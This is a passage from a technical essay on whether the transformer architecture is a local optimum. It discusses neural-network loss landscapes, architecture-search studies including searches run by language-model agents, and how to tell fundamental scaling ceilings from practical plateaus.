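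Adding a unit gives gradient descent new directions to move in. If the loss decreases along one of them, a bad local minimum becomes a saddle point. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, adding one unit eliminated the minima with a single reversed unit, but some minima with two or more reversed units remained. Adding one unit also helped less when the teacher network was larger.

| Units in the teacher | Runs reaching the global minimum, equal width | With one extra unit |
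|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86% | 99.7% |
| 11 | 56% | 94% |
| 14 | 28% | 81% |
| 17 | 13% | 58% |
| 19 | 7% | 44% |

A network with thousands of units might therefore need many more than two extra ones. Training must also be able to switch off units the network doesn't need. When Huang and colleagues forced every unit's weights to keep a fixed length, a student with two extra units never got close to zero loss.

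### What extreme width guarantees

If a network is wide enough, gradient descent provably reaches zero training loss. Du, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for squared error and smooth nonlinear functions. Let e be the list of the network's errors on its n training examples. One step of training changes it to approximately

e_new = (I − ηG) e

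Here, I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and G is an n × n table of how much a weight change made for one example alters the output for another. In a very wide network, correcting the errors changes each weight only slightly, so G stays almost constant. Every step then shrinks the errors by at least a fixed fraction, so they approach zero.

For networks that add each layer's result to a running total, as transformers do, the proof requires a width of about n⁴H², where n is the number of training examples and H is the number of layers. With 1,000 examples and ten layers, that is about a hundred trillion units, ignoring constant factors. The proof also relies on the weights staying close to their random starting values, so it is little help in understanding how real networks learn useful internal features.

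A weaker guarantee needs much less width. Sun and colleagues review a proof that a network has no bad basins if its last hidden layer has at least one unit per training example. Bad local minima can still exist, but only as flat regions with a way down somewhere along the edge. Descent could stop in such a region because the slope there is zero. For the sigmoid, a common nonlinear function, researchers have constructed training data that produce a bad minimum however wide the network is.

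Language models don't come close to meeting even this condition. If each of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens counts as an example, the layer would need 1.4 trillion units, 20 times the number of parameters in the whole model.

Both guarantees are about training loss, which can be a poor guide to performance on new data. Wide networks can reach zero training loss even when the training labels are random and there is no pattern to learn. The student and teacher experiments avoid this problem, but their networks have only two layers.

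Still, the theory and the experiments support the scaling view in one respect, since larger networks are easier to train. At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and every added weight provides another direction in which the loss might fall. Scaling up a transformer can therefore reduce its optimization error as well as its representation error.

### Evidence from transformers

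No theorem shows whether training a full-sized language model gets stuck below what its architecture allows. *An Optimal Control Approach To Transformer Training* (2026) points out that the standard conditions for gradient descent to find a global minimum include convexity (roughly, a loss landscape with a single bowl), and neural networks usually don't meet that condition. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) proves that training succeeds only for a restricted class of teachers, the models a transformer is trained to match. The best evidence for larger models comes from measurements.

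At a local minimum, the loss can't curve downward in any direction. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked for downward curvature at more than 3,000 points in over 100 training runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. They found it throughout pretraining, so the models weren't at a local minimum. After the first phase of training, the downward curvature was less than a tenth as strong as the strongest upward curvature.

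*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) also reports downward curvature, but finds it at least as strong as the upward curvature after adjusting for how the optimizer scales its steps. Cai and colleagues warn that measuring a single batch exaggerates downward curvature, so differences in method might explain some of the disagreement.

The largest model measured is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found directions in which its loss on Wikipedia text curved steeply downward. They call the result only indicative because they don't know what data OpenAI used, and a model can be at a minimum for its own training data without being at one for other text.

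Training can also level off without being trapped. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of 93 and 170 million parameters and quadrupled the batch size whenever progress slowed. Larger batches make the steps less noisy, and the loss fell further after each increase. Cutting the step size by the same factor had almost the same effect. The noise had apparently been keeping the models from reaching a lower loss. In another experiment, they made the same increase at different times in different runs, and all the runs ended up on the same loss curve. That would be hard to explain if the landscape were full of traps. Zhou and colleagues say their theory can't fully explain the shared curve.

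### Do separate runs find the same basin?

If bad basins were a serious problem, training runs from different random starts should often end up in different ones. Comparing their weights directly is misleading, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, undid such rearrangements in separately trained GPT-2 models. The loss then stayed low or hardly rose along the straight line between one model's weights and the other's.

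Researchers usually take this to mean that the two models are in the same basin. According to *BUMP* (2026), this was the first such result for transformers, and a well-known earlier demonstration on other networks worked only when those networks were 16 to 32 times wider than normal. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the method to mixtures of experts. It also notes that in ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, the connection improves with width but worsens with depth, so the GPT-2 result may not hold for much deeper models.

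A low-loss path between two models doesn't prove that they learned the same thing. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a finding that very wide models have such a path between them even without any rearrangement, possibly because a model halfway between them behaves like an ensemble of the two. Even if every run ends in the same basin, there could be a deeper one that the usual training never reaches.

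The shape of a basin also depends on what researchers measure. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers shift a model's weights in random directions, its benchmark scores stay nearly constant up to a point and then collapse. Measures based on the probabilities the model assigns to answers change smoothly instead.

Ordinary pretraining probably doesn't leave transformers in bad local minima of their average loss, at least at the sizes researchers have studied closely. Training can still miss good weights, as the distilled model that beat a fitted floor showed. But that result concerned loss on new text and may have had nothing to do with a bad minimum. Parity is a clearer failure, since transformers that can express it often can't learn even their training examples.

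### From "no bad minima" to "no better design"

Even if large transformers don't get stuck in training, another architecture might reach a lower loss, because the global minimum is only the lowest loss that one architecture can reach.

Take a task with two input bits, where the answer should be 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. A deep linear network (with an extra input fixed at 1) has no bad minima here, and yet the best it can do is answer 0.5 every time, for an average squared error of 0.25. A network with two ReLU units can compute the answer exactly:

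max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The ReLU network has the worse loss landscape, because its training can get stuck. If both units start with weights of −1 and −1, they output zero for every input, so the slope is zero and training stays at an error of 0.5. But the ReLU network is also the only one of the two that can solve the task, with an error of zero at its global minimum.

The same reasoning applies to the transformer. If graph connectivity is outside TC⁰, no weights let a transformer solve it for graphs of every size in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so no optimizer can find them. Bad minima in training wouldn't count against the design, since a better optimizer might escape them. Whether the transformer is a local optimum depends on how it compares with similar architectures.

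## Whether better designs can be found by search

Jones worries that the field is stuck in the landscape of architectures, not the landscape of weights. Researchers have completely mapped a few small architecture landscapes, and AI systems have started to search larger ones.

### One change or two

Suppose a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose whether a network has 12 or 48 layers and whether it has shortcuts, which add each layer's input to its output. The losses in this table are invented.

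| | No shortcuts | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| 48 layers | 3.10 | 2.80 |

A developer who starts with 12 layers and no shortcuts and tries one change at a time will keep that design. Adding layers raises the loss because a deep network without shortcuts is hard to train, and adding shortcuts to the shallow network also raises it slightly. Making both changes lowers the loss to 2.80. The starting design is therefore a local optimum if each step makes one change, but not if a step can combine two.

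Changing more choices at each step leaves fewer local optima but requires more training runs. A design with 30 yes-or-no choices has 30 neighbours that differ from it in one choice, 435 in two and 4,060 in three. If a step could change any number of the choices, the best design would always be one step away, but finding it could take a billion runs.

When two changes each do harm alone but help together, a third change can sometimes make them helpful one at a time. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) describes this for genes, where evolution can later undo the third mutation. In the example above, a new kind of normalization might be the third change. The 12-layer design would then never have been a local optimum, because adding the normalization would have improved it.

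Showing that a design is a local optimum requires checking every possible single change to it. There is no complete list of the changes a researcher could make to a transformer, and new ones keep becoming possible. In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) review evidence that allowing more alternatives at each position in a gene can create indirect paths to the highest fitness peak. Inventing a new type of layer could likewise create indirect paths to the best architecture.

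### Landscapes that researchers have mapped

Researchers built the NASBench-101 benchmark by training about 423,000 small convolutional networks to sort pictures into ten classes. Each network repeats a block with up to five operations of three possible types, joined by up to nine connections. In *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, Huang and Li (2023) took the 359,000 designs with all five operations and counted adding a connection, removing one or changing one operation as a single step between designs.

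About one design in 61 (5,908 in total) is a local optimum, meaning that it scores higher than every design one change away. A block of this size allows at most 31 single changes, so if the scores followed no pattern, at least one design in 32 would be a local optimum by chance. The scores therefore vary more smoothly than random scores would, but there are still thousands of designs at which a search by single changes would stop.

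The simplest such search is hill climbing, which starts from a random design, tests all its neighbours, moves to the best one and repeats until no neighbour is better. On NASBench-101 this takes about three steps on average. Half of the starting designs lead to a local optimum with an accuracy above 94.3%, which is better than 98.6% of all designs. Good local optima tend to have large basins, meaning that many starting designs lead to them.

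White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, found that hill climbing could beat much more elaborate methods once they reduced the noise in the scores. Scores are noisy because the same design reaches a slightly different accuracy each time it is trained from new random weights. The NASBench-101 benchmark has three training runs for each design, and searches normally use one of them at random. When White and colleagues used the average of the three instead, hill climbing did better than every other method they tried on the benchmark, with 300 evaluations for each method.

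They also counted local optima in a smaller benchmark, NAS-Bench-201, which has 15,625 designs.

| Score used for each design | Local optima | Starting designs that lead to the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One training run | 55 | 6.7% |
| A random number | 616 | 0.7% |

The last row is close to the 625 local optima that theory predicts. Each design has 24 neighbours, so with random scores it has a 1 in 25 chance of beating them all. The middle row has more local optima than the first because a lucky training run can make a design look better than neighbours that are actually better. Some of the 5,908 local optima in NASBench-101 may be false for the same reason.

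Hill climbing can do well even in a landscape with thousands of local optima, because it only has to reach one of the many good designs rather than the best one, and it can start again from another design when it stops. Huang and Li also tested how hard it is to leave a local optimum by making two random changes and then climbing again. From most local optima, this led to a different one more than half the time. But if the first local optimum was already good, the new one was rarely better.

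That last finding is the most relevant to the transformer, which researchers have been refining since 2017. In these landscapes, it was easy to turn a random design into a good one but hard to improve it further.

### From small image networks to language models

A search can find only designs that are in its search space. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes, the best design in the NAS-Bench-201 benchmark has an accuracy of 73.5%, and several search methods find it. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, let their search insert parts from other published code, and it beat the earlier methods by 1.8 percentage points. The best design in the original space was no longer the best once the space was expanded. NAS-Bench-201 contains no attention layers, so even a perfect search of it couldn't have discovered the transformer.

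Short training runs can also rank designs wrongly. In NASBench-101, the ranking after about a third of the full training had a correlation of 0.90 with the final ranking, but the correlation was only 0.50 after a twenty-seventh of the training. Anyone searching for a better language model has to rely on training runs far smaller than the intended one, and some designs improve or worsen relative to others as compute grows.

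A language model design can also falsely appear to be a local optimum because a change may need new training settings to show its full benefit, as the boundary operator did. A researcher who tested each change individually without retuning could wrongly conclude that none helped.

Rankings also don't always carry over between tasks. Designs that did well on one set of pictures tended to do well on others, but Huang and Li found considerable differences when the same designs had to recognise hand gestures from muscle signals or predict fluid flow. They did not study transformers because training enough of them would have cost too much. The image benchmarks are therefore evidence that architecture landscapes can have many local optima and still be easy to search at first, but they don't show how many changes separate the transformer from a better design.

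### Long climbs

A field can also progress slowly without being at a local optimum. Much of the theory about this comes from evolutionary biology, where a genotype corresponds to a design, a mutation to a step, and fitness to the score.

Biologists often use the NK model, which has N yes-or-no choices, each linked to K others. The score is a sum

f(x) = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N

in which each term fᵢ depends on choice i and the K choices linked to it. If K is 0, the choices don't affect one another, so there is a single peak and any uphill path reaches it in at most N steps. A larger K means more interactions and usually more peaks.

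Kaznatcheev proved that finding even a local peak in an NK landscape is PLS-complete when K is 2 or more. PLS (polynomial local search) is a class of problems that ask for any local optimum, where a computer can quickly score a candidate and check its neighbours. A PLS-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a method that could quickly find a local peak in every NK landscape with K = 2 could be used to solve every PLS problem quickly. Most researchers don't believe that is possible. The result applies to all methods, including ones that jump around the landscape.

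Kaznatcheev's proof also shows, with no unproven assumption, that in some of these landscapes every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. A small example shows how an uphill path can be so much longer than the distance it covers. Take three yes-or-no choices, written as 0s and 1s, and let the score rise by one at each step of this path:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

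Every design except the last has a better neighbour, so there is only one peak. A search that accepts the first improvement it finds may take all seven steps, although the peak differs from the starting design in only one choice. With 30 choices, the same pattern gives a path of more than a billion steps.

Here a climber who compared all the neighbours before each step would go straight to the peak, but theorists have found landscapes where even more careful methods take far too long. In some single-peaked landscapes that Kaznatcheev describes, every design has an uphill path to the peak of fewer than N steps, but a climber who picks uphill steps at random needs, on average, a number of steps that grows faster than any power of N. Srivastava and colleagues cite a landscape with 120 genes in which a population making one improvement every second would need longer than the age of the universe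 to reach the peak.

Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, went further by building landscapes with no short uphill path from a given starting point. The choices in these landscapes come in groups of eight, and each group interacts only with its neighbors in a chain. Other methods can find the best solution quickly when interactions are this sparse, so the difficulty comes from requiring every step to be an improvement.

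Slow progress on the transformer therefore has several possible explanations. Researchers may be at a local optimum, or on a long climb where an improvement is always available but each one is small. They may also be near the top, since Huang and Li found that landscapes tend to flatten around the best designs. But changes such as the boundary operator seem to improve the standard transformer. If these count as single changes, the standard transformer is not at a local optimum. Even then, a long series of such improvements might not lead to the best design.

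The long climbs occur in worst-case landscapes that theorists built on purpose, and nobody has shown that architecture landscapes resemble them. Srivastava and colleagues warn that it is unknown whether such landscapes are common in nature or even occur there. Counting peaks is a poor way to judge how hard a landscape is to search, because some measured landscapes are easier to search than their number of peaks suggests. For one metabolic enzyme, researchers found many peaks, yet uphill paths led to the high ones from a very large share of the possible starting points.

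### Searches run by AI systems

Older search methods choose from a list of parts that people drew up. A language model can write new code, so in principle it can make a change of any size.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system of language models that proposes designs, writes the code, trains the networks and analyses the results. It keeps a list of the 50 best designs so far and makes each new one by modifying one of the top ten. It can also look up ideas from about 100 research papers. Xu and colleagues confined it to linear attention and used DeltaNet, a design of that type by human researchers, as the standard to beat.

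| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,350 of 1,773 designs passed |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | 105 of about 150 rated state of the art |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 designs tested |

The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. In the final test, the best design averaged 52.0% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, another recurrent design. Xu and colleagues point out that the best design's gain over DeltaNet is nearly three times Mamba2's, but it is still only about one percentage point.

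The advantage shrank on six benchmarks not used in the search, where the five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.3 points. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly and needed at least 40% more memory, so they would look worse in a comparison that held training time and memory equal. The final test did not include an ordinary transformer.

The number of state-of-the-art designs found rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the search was not running out of discoveries. But the number of such designs could keep rising even if the best design stopped improving, because each new one only has to beat a fixed standard. The average loss and benchmark score of the top 50 designs were still improving late in the search, which is better evidence that it had not run out.

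An experiment suggests that a search that seems to have stopped improving can still make progress with a different kind of change. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) first had a language model propose up to 160 complete networks for a task. The model then divided its best network into up to 20 parts and wrote up to eight alternatives for each. Finally, a conventional evolutionary search tried up to 160 combinations. The resulting networks beat published designs on 11 of 17 tasks, most of which involved classifying images, signals or text.

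The language model's proposals improved quickly and then levelled off. For several combinations of task and language model, switching to conventional evolutionary search at that point gave a better network than using the same number of evaluations on further proposals. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a language model treats each proposal as a fresh attempt and doesn't systematically test how parts work together. Evolutionary search does test this systematically, so it can find improvements that the language model misses.

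Jeong and colleagues repeated the process ten times on six tasks, and the conventional search improved performance by a statistically significant amount on three. For example, it lowered the average error in predicting the results of chess games from 36.6% to 34.6%. On the other three, the average error rose slightly.

The choice of parts mattered more than the search method. Random combinations did about as well as evolution, with each winning on three of the six tasks. On the CIFARTile image task, 160 random combinations of the language model's parts gave an error of 11%, while 1,000 random designs from an earlier, more general search space gave 69%. Every task was small enough to run on one graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, and none involved generating text.

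Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, came closer to hill climbing on language models themselves. A GPT-5.4 agent started from a transformer with about 8.6 million parameters, made one change to its code, trained it for five minutes and kept the change only if the loss fell. Another agent did the same but could change only training settings such as the learning rate. The two agents and a random search over designs ran a total of 3,106 experiments on English text, proteins and drug-like molecules written as strings of characters.

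On English, changing only the settings lowered the loss from 1.153 to 1.147 bits per byte, and also allowing changes to the architecture lowered it to 1.123. The architecture changes accounted for 81% of the gain. On molecules, the agent restricted to settings did slightly better, with a loss of 0.581 against 0.586, apparently because the other agent wasted experiments on changing a design that was already good enough. On proteins, the differences were too small to interpret.

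The agent found different designs for the three kinds of data, but when Wijaya moved the 41 successful changes from one kind of data to another, all of them worked about equally well. He concludes that the designs differed because the agent had tried changes in a different order, rather than because each kind of data needed its own architecture. Another search from the same transformer could therefore end at a different design. Five-minute runs are also an unreliable guide to longer runs, since their ranking of 20 designs had a correlation of only 0.54 with the ranking after two hours.

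### Familiar designs

So far, the published systems have mostly recombined known ideas. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the components of ASI-Arch's designs came from. The model attributed 51.7% to the research papers, 38.2% to the system's analysis of its own experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, original ideas accounted for only 6.6%. Most of these designs relied on gates and convolutions, both already well established.

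Wijaya's agent rediscovered components that many language models already use, such as gated feed-forward layers, without being told to look for them. However, GPT-5.4's training data very probably described these components. Yoshimura and colleagues say that language models' proposals are often biased towards a narrow set of patterns from their training data. In their system, an algorithm decides roughly where and how to change the network, and the language model only fills in the details. They found that relying less on the language model could lead to better designs.

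It is hard to measure whether a design is new. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) describes a system that rejects any design whose code is too similar to code in a large collection of known networks. This removes near-copies, but a programmer can write the same network in very different ways, so passing the filter is weak evidence that a design is a new idea. The filter can also reject new designs, because a small change in code can produce a network that behaves very differently.

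These designs are familiar partly because of the searches' rules, so their familiarity isn't good evidence that language models can't go further. ASI-Arch had to stay within linear attention. It stopped any training run that was more than twice as slow as the standard, which would exclude many designs that need new software or chips. It also rejected any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that such a network must have had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. This check is usually sensible, but it might also reject a design as overwhelmingly better as Jones hopes for.

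Testing small models first creates another bias. Judging by parameter and token counts, ASI-Arch's final runs used about 1,000 times as much compute as its first ones, but only about 1/5,000 as much as Chinchilla's. Kaiser's test allows a rival to start out slower if it improves faster, but ASI-Arch would have rejected such a design in the first round. Companies with far larger budgets may have run searches that could find one, but they keep their architectures secret.

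## How to tell a fundamental ceiling from a practical plateau

A single better design would prove that the transformer isn't the best possible architecture. However many rivals fail, the next one might succeed, so proving that the transformer is the best would require a lower bound, which is a loss or amount of compute that no design can get below.

Computer scientists have proved limits that no method can beat for a few problems. Any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 8,530 for 1,000 items. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, needs at most 8,977. We therefore know, without testing other comparison methods, that none can reduce merge sort's worst case for 1,000 items by more than about 5%.

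No one has proved a useful bound of this kind on the compute needed to predict real text. Entropy is a lower bound on the loss, but nobody knows the entropy of English precisely enough to tell whether a transformer has reached it. Researchers can calculate the entropy exactly for artificial data, such as random walks between the points of a graph with known probabilities, and then measure how far above it a model's loss levels off. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that power laws fit the losses on such walks nearly as well as they fit losses on natural language. However, a transformer that reaches the bound on random walks might not reach it on English.

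Beating the transformer at one budget doesn't prove that it has a ceiling either, since it might reach the same loss with more compute.

### Two laws with different floors

Suppose the losses of two designs follow these laws, where x is compute relative to a base run:

Law 1: L = 2.0 + 1.0 · x^(−0.15)

Law 2: L = 1.8 + 1.2 · x^(−0.12)

| Compute (x) | Loss under law 1 | Loss under law 2 |
|---|---|---|
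| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 1.80 |

Only the second design can get below a loss of 2.0, yet the two designs' losses differ by no more than about 0.01 over the first hundredfold increase in compute.

Suppose random starting weights and data order make the loss vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference in loss between one run of each design then has a standard deviation of about 0.028, which is larger than the gap of 0.01 at x = 100. A researcher would need about 28 runs of each design to detect that gap with reasonable confidence. At x = 10,000 the gap is 0.054, so a single run of each would probably show which design is better at that budget, though not where either design's loss will level off.

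Law 1 also has the larger exponent, so choosing by exponent alone would mean picking the design with the higher loss floor. That design needs 45 times as much compute as the other to reach a loss of 2.1, and it can't reach 2.0 with any amount of compute. The other design can reach 2.0 with about three million times the compute of the base run.

The two laws could also be two fits to the same transformer. With noise of 0.02 and no runs beyond x = 100, both would fit, so the floor could be either 2.0 or 1.8. Leaving the floor out of the formula is worse. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that this can easily make exponents less than half as large as they should be. For law 1, a power law with no floor that matches the losses at x = 1 and x = 100 has an exponent of about 0.04 instead of 0.15.

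### How far to trust a fitted curve

Real scaling experiments have the same problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for different curves that fit the same training runs about equally well. On artificial data, they found two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible. When extrapolated to 300 times the compute range of the data, the two curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 74.6.

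They then fitted curves to four sets of real training runs using the standard method and searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. Those curves differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor fitting. The standard method's error was 2% to 180% above the minimum, so a better fit would rule out some of the alternatives.

The floor is the least reliable part of a fitted law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted separate laws to different samples of 128 training runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws gave similar predictions near the data but very different floors. The researchers conclude that a floor estimate isn't reliable until the curve has started to level off. Comparing two designs by extrapolating far enough amounts to comparing their estimated floors.

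*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that errors in the exponent widen the forecast's uncertainty in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the data. An error of 0.01 changes the predicted reducible loss by about 6% at 300 times the range of the data and by about 15% at a million times.

All of this assumes that the curve keeps its shape, but *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes curves that switch from one power law to another. In an experiment on four-digit addition, performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. The paper's formula could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. If a break is sharp enough, no number of runs from well before it can predict what follows.

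*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that many scaling curves start out flat, close to the model's initial performance, before following a power law. A plateau may therefore be this early stretch, before performance starts to improve steeply.

### Keeping the architecture and changing the training

The most direct way to test a supposed ceiling is to keep the architecture and change the training recipe. If the model then passes the limit, the limit wasn't fundamental. More precise arithmetic got models past such a limit in Khatri and colleagues' early reinforcement learning experiments. Failing to pass a limit is weaker evidence that it is fundamental, because the right recipe may be one nobody has tried.

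A simplified model by Wang shows why the training recipe matters. The network has to learn a sum of independent components, some large but most small. Its error comes partly from components that the architecture can never represent and partly from components that it can represent but hasn't learned yet. Better training changes the order in which the network learns components, so it can reduce the second kind of error but not the first. At any single budget, researchers can measure only the total of the two.

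The order of learning also affects the exponent. In one of Wang's examples, where the squared size of the k-th largest component is proportional to k^(−1.6), the exponent can be anything from 0.15 to 0.40 depending on the order, even though the architecture and the floor stay the same. A slowly falling loss is therefore weak evidence against an architecture. Real networks don't learn neatly separate components, so these numbers don't apply to them.

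A change of recipe can also seem to remove a ceiling that it has only bypassed. If the new recipe lets the model write a chain of thought before answering, a better score doesn't measure what the model can compute in one pass. If the recipe adds new data, the old limit may have come from the old data.

Researchers can also look directly for weights that beat the limit. Finding them would show that the limit is a plateau caused by training, because no weights can beat a true ceiling. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, for example, a distilled model beat a fitted floor. If a transformer learned from a better-performing rival architecture and then matched it, the original gap must have come from training.

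Better weights can exist without being useful. For example, the hand-set weights that compute parity are too fragile for ordinary training to find. For a company that has to train its models, such a limit may be as bad as a fundamental ceiling.

### Comparing architectures

Researchers can use the compute multiplier to tell whether the transformer and a rival have different floors, if they compare the two over a wide enough range of budgets. If the floors are equal, the multiplier stays constant or rises by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute. If the transformer's floor is higher, the multiplier eventually rises by a growing factor with each tenfold increase.

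In the two-law example, the first design needs 1.1 times as much compute as the second to reach a loss of 2.5, 4.8 times as much to reach 2.2 and 45 times as much to reach 2.1. Each tenfold increase in the first design's compute raises this multiplier by a factor of about 1.7 between the first two losses and about 3 between the last two. A researcher would need runs spanning more than four orders of magnitude of compute to see this acceleration, and Chen and colleagues compared their designs over two.

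Each design also needs its own tuned settings. Reusing the standard transformer's settings hid the boundary operator's growing advantage, even though it raised the loss of an eight-block model by only 0.008, less than half the noise assumed above.

Even with good tuning, the conclusion can depend on what researchers assume about the floors. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers with normalization layers before each attention and feed-forward layer to transformers with them after, trying at least 128 combinations of settings at each size. When they fitted a separate floor for each version, normalization afterwards eventually did better, at sizes beyond those they tested, but when they fitted one shared floor, normalization beforehand stayed ahead. They preferred normalization beforehand because it did better at sizes near those tested and was easier to tune, and the field had also settled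 on it after nearly three years.

Chen and colleagues also used a shared floor, fitted to the standard transformer. This makes the exponents easier to compare, but it prevents their fits from showing whether any new design has a lower floor.

### Enlarging the problem

The test is sharper when a theorem predicts the size at which a design should fail. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that decides which points of a graph are connected. They measured a graph by its diameter, the greatest number of lines separating any two connected points by the shortest route.

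A model with L layers can provably handle every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L, but if its weights can't be negative, it must fail on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1. The base is 3 because each layer triples the model's reach. Suppose each point's vector lists all the points within r lines of it. Attention can link two points whose lists overlap, and these may be up to 2r lines apart. It then adds one point's list to the other's, which extends the reach by another r, to 3r.

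The trained models failed where the theorem predicted. The limit is 9 with two layers and 27 with three, and in both cases the models were more than 99% accurate for points within the limit and unreliable beyond it. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit as the simplified one. The three-layer model also trained on larger graphs, so depth wasn't the only difference, but it's very unlikely that something else produced both numbers.

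Another failure in the same study had a different cause. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 points got nearly all new graphs of that kind right, but almost none that consisted of two separate chains of ten points, although no two connected points were more than nine lines apart. Adding layers and searching extensively for better settings didn't help.

According to Ye and colleagues' analysis, such models learn the shortcut of guessing that two points are connected if both have many lines. Training on graphs with a diameter above nine reinforces this shortcut because the model has no correct method for them. When they removed these graphs from the training data, the same architecture could handle the chains.

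This test is easy to misread if the training examples stop near the predicted size. A one-layer model has a limit of 3, but when trained only on graphs with a diameter of up to 2, it failed on chains that required 3. Researchers therefore need to vary the model's depth and the size of its training examples separately. The limit should change with depth if it comes from the architecture, and with example size if it comes from the data.

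### Forecasting a large run

Researchers can usually find some formula that fits results they already have. Publishing a forecast before a large run prevents them from choosing a formula to match its result. If performance levels off at a ceiling that the fit missed, the loss should end up higher than forecast. If the fit assumed too high a minimum loss, the loss may end up lower than forecast.

The Marin project did this for Delphi, a series of transformers of different sizes. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast for the largest model (25 billion parameters) was within 0.2% of its final loss. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run. In the two-law example, at 300 times the largest budget used for the fit (x = 30,000), the laws predict losses of 2.21 and 2.15, a difference of about 3%. A forecast as accurate as Marin's could therefore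 be used to tell the laws apart.

Mlodozeniec and Frei's results are consistent with the Delphi forecast's success, because they describe the whole range of curves that fit the data, and researchers may still pick a good one. The forecast covers only one design and one run, so it shows that a well-tuned transformer can improve predictably, but not where it will level off or whether a different design would do better.

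A small forecast miss can leave a lot of room for error in the floor. The loss of Chen and colleagues' largest model was 0.03 below the forecast, which they count as a success for their scaling law. But the two laws in the example are also 0.03 apart at a comparable distance beyond the fit (x = 800), and their floors differ by 0.2.

A run that ends worse than forecast doesn't prove there is a ceiling either, because training may have become unstable. Khatri and colleagues extended several reinforcement learning recipes beyond the range used to fit the forecasts, and the stable ones stayed close to their forecasts.

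### Ordinary causes of a plateau

Researchers have to rule out more ordinary causes of a plateau before blaming the architecture. One is overfitting, where the loss keeps falling on the training text but not on new text. Training on more fresh text should help in that case. If the architecture can't represent the pattern, the loss on the training text will usually level off too. But a model large enough to memorise its training examples can have a low training loss without being able to compute the general rule.

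Poor settings are harder to spot. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings per model size to get an accurate scaling law, and with four they could see no law. In models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random combinations will therefore all miss that range 72% of the time in the smaller model and 27% of the time in the larger one. Because poor tuning hurts small models more, it can make a design seem to improve faster with scale than it does.

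Thorough tuning is feasible at these sizes. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

Benchmarks can produce false plateaus. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 95%, whatever its design. When strong models with different designs all give the same "wrong" answer, it is worth checking the official one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a multiple-choice score can also stop rising while the model's loss is still improving.

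Marin reports that the accuracy of Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations stays near chance, even though the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve smoothly. Someone who saw only the accuracy might conclude that scaling had no effect.

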